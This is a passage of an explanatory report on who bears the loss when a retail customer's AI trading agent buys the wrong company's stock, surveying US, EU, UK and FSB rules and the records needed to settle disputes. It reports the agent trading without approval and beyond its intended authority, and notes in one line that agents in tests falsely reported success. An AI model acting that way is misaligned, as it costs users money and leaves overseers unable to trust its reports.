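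If she had been asked to approve the purchase of XYZ Energy, she would have had a chance to catch the error, but she would still have borne the loss if she approved it. Under Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement*, the company's own assistant cannot execute a trade until the customer confirms it on a final screen, and the customer alone is responsible for checking the details.

Coinbase also offers Coinbase Advisor, which has stronger duties because it is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser. That makes it a fiduciary, so it must act in the customer's interest. It needs the customer's approval before it acts. Even so, its terms make customers fully responsible for their own trading, according to Finder.

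### Why SIPC would not cover the loss

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers when a US broker fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice.

In the example, no shares were missing from the account. It held the XYZ Energy shares the broker had bought, and those shares lost value. If the broker had failed that afternoon, SIPC would have tried to restore her XYZ Energy shares, not exchange them for the ones she wanted. Some agents also trade assets that SIPC does not protect, which at Robinhood include cryptocurrency and futures.

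### What US rules require

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The rule applies whatever technology the broker uses, but it does not explain how to supervise an agent. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) offers some suggestions. It was the regulator's first annual report to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Those risks include agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended to give them, and the agent that bought XYZ Energy did both.

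FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider how to track agents' decisions and restrict their actions, and where a person should review the agents' work. The report creates no new rules, but FINRA planned to examine how firms manage AI in 2026, according to GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that FINRA also asked firms in January how they were approaching agents.

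The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once an AI system can act. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in October 2026 that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Both can be right if the duties stay the same but take more work to meet.

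A broker's duties to a customer who brings her own agent are less clear. FINRA addresses its suggestions to firms that are exploring or developing agents, and Robinhood describes outside agents as third-party tools it doesn't control. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. A broker that only carries out an outside agent's order can argue that it made no recommendation. The Market Access Rule is also little help, since a $1,500 order for a large company's stock would normally pass the checks it requires.

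Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, raised this problem with the SEC in a June 23 letter that five colleagues also signed. They asked 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent limits or removes any of the broker's duties. They also asked what liability developers bear, when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order limits, transaction logs and dispute procedures. Another question was whether Congress needed to change the law.

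The lawmakers' letter asked for answers by July 31 but imposes no duties on anyone. elmerdata.ai's *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a personal blog post, found no public reply by August 13, and neither a reply nor an SEC rule on retail trading agents appears to have followed by December. In October, an SEC division director told investment advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", according to Jarvis's *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (2026). The same month, the SEC announced plans to examine financial firms' use of AI, but the aim was to protect the firms against cyberattacks, as Corso's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* (2026) reported.

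Responsibility is even harder to assign when an agent breaks a rule that depends on intent, such as the ban on spoofing in US commodities law. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), by lawyers from Husch Blackwell, points out that if an agent places and withdraws orders on its own logic, it is unclear who intended to cancel them. By contrast, a claim over the wrong purchase would not normally require proof that anyone meant to make it.

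### The EU and the UK

In the EU, neither RTS 6 nor ESMA's February briefing on algorithmic trading places duties on retail customers, and ESMA does not appear to have taken a position on agents that these customers connect to their own accounts. The in-depth section on frontier AI in ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026), published in September, is about cyber risks.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published its expectations for agentic AI in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built an AI system or bought it from a supplier, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who bring their own agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed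 it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

A developer can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider. If its agent gives financial advice, for example, the developer may need the FCA's authorisation. The FCA also expects AI providers to back their disclaimers with operational safeguards.

The FCA's binding Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A broker that warns customers that agents misinterpret instructions would struggle to argue that the purchase of XYZ Energy was unforeseeable. It could still argue that the customer's agent caused the harm.

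The FCA and three other UK regulators also addressed how existing law applies to personal agents in a joint statement on October 30, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They want businesses to consider who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake and how the consumer can put it right, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

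The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, issued final guidance on AI in October. It recommends that firms define when an agent must ask for human approval, based on the risk of each use, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The FSB dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

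| Rule or document | Status | Bearing on the wrong purchase |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on US brokers | Requires reasonable supervision, without specifying how to supervise a customer's own agent |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance | Suggests tracking and restricting what agents do |
| Foster and Sherman's letter | Questions | Asks whether an outside agent changes the broker's duties |
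| RTS 6 | Binding on EU firms that trade by algorithm | Does not bind the customer |
| ESMA's February briefing | Guidance for national regulators | Covers firms' algorithms |
| UK Consumer Duty and authorisation rules | Binding | The broker must avoid causing foreseeable harm, and the developer may need authorisation |
| FCA's November page and the joint UK statement | Guidance | Ask firms to plan for agents' mistakes |
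| FSB's October guidance | Guidance | Would have firms define when an agent needs approval |

None of these settles who must refund the $300.

### The customer, the broker or the developer

CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post about professional investment firms, argues that once software makes the trades, the decision that matters is how the system is designed, so responsibility lies with the people who design, approve and oversee it. That works for a fund that controls its whole system, but no single party designed the retail investor's system. She wrote the instruction and turned off approval, the broker built the order tools, and another company developed the agent.

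The case for leaving the loss with the customer is that she chose the agent, set its limits and would have kept any profit. If XYZ Energy had risen 20%, she might never have reported the mistake. If brokers had to refund every mistaken purchase that lost money but had no claim on those that gained, customers would have an incentive to take more risk and describe their losses as mistakes.

This argument is weakest when the instruction was clear. The customer could not inspect the model or correct its reading before the order went out. Robinhood also makes her responsible for monitoring an agent that it warns may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". But she chose to turn approval off, which weakens her claim.

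The broker is better placed to prevent mistakes, because every order passes through its systems and it can build one check for all its customers. It could require the agent to submit the company's full name with the stock symbol and reject any order in which they don't match. This would catch a garbled symbol, but not an agent that had confused the two companies, because the name and symbol it submitted would both be XYZ Energy's. The broker could catch that error before the trade only by comparing the order with what the customer typed into another company's application. She would lose some privacy if that text were shared, and checking it would delay her trades.

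That objection is weaker when the customer creates the agent inside the broker's own app, because the broker can more easily see the instruction. Even so, Robinhood includes its usual disclaimer about third-party agents on the product page for its in-app agents.

The developer is the only party that can improve how the agent reads instructions, and it may see the same failure across many customers. Making the developer pay would give it a reason to fix the problem. But the error may have started elsewhere. Robinhood, for example, gives agents a tool that finds a stock symbol from a full or partial company name. If the agent searched for "XYZ" and such a tool returned only XYZ Energy, the broker's tool would be at least partly to blame. There may also be two developers, one that trained the model and another that built the agent around it.

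US law has not settled what duties developers have. The Husch Blackwell lawyers say an agent that recommends or makes trades may be giving investment advice, in which case the legal adviser could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates US derivatives. Its staff will not recommend action against some software companies for failing to register if the only reason they would have to register is that their software passively lets users trade derivatives, subject to conditions, according to Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking*. An agent that chooses the trades is not obviously passive, so its developer cannot rely on this staff position.

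Assigning the loss according to which step failed would be fairer. The developer would pay if the model misread a clear instruction. The broker would pay if its tool returned the wrong company or if the broker failed to enforce a limit it had promised. The customer would pay if her instruction could have meant either company. But nobody will hire an expert to investigate a $300 loss, so the contract is likely to determine who pays in small disputes, which leaves the customer with the loss unless the records make the cause obvious.

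### The records a dispute needs

The broker's order history would show the same $1,500 purchase of XYZ Energy whether the customer had typed the wrong name, the search tool had returned the wrong company, the model had chosen the wrong one of two results, or the application had garbled the symbol. An investigator would need the records below to tell these errors apart.

| Record | What it would show in the example | Who is likely to hold it |
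|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Whether she named XYZ Inc., and when | The AI application |
| The data shown to the model | Whether the search returned XYZ Inc., XYZ Energy or both | The broker and the AI application |
| The model and settings in force | Which version of the model ran, and when she turned off approval | The AI company and the broker |
| The order | Which symbol the agent submitted, and what the broker bought | The broker |
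| The checks passed | Which limits the gate applied, and whether the agent previewed the order and received a warning | The broker |

One company may not have all of these. Robinhood says that once a customer shares her data with an AI provider, that provider's terms govern the data. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare an instruction with what the agent did, which would help in this case. A customer who uses an outside agent should still save her own copy of the conversation, because the AI application may not keep it as long as the broker keeps the order.

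FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for these records, because it might choose the right company the second time. The agent's explanation of its mistake is also weak evidence, since agents in Li's tests falsely reported success.

A record of changes to the settings matters as much as a record of the conversation. In a retail dispute, a log of only the current settings would not show whether the customer turned off approval before or after the purchase. In January 2025, the investment firm Two Sigma settled SEC charges for $90 million after a researcher changed its live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight, according to CFA Institute.

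The log should be hard to alter unnoticed, because whoever keeps it may also be the party that would have to pay. The broker and the company behind the AI application could each keep a copy and exchange digests, so that neither could edit its copy without the other finding out. Because full logs contain private financial information, the companies could keep only what the agent used for each order.

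Accurate times also affect how much she can claim. Suppose the broker notified her within a minute of the purchase, when XYZ Energy had fallen only 1%. She would have lost $15 by selling then. The broker or developer could argue that she caused the other $285 of the loss by waiting. To rebut this, she would need a record showing that the notification arrived late or named only "XYZ".
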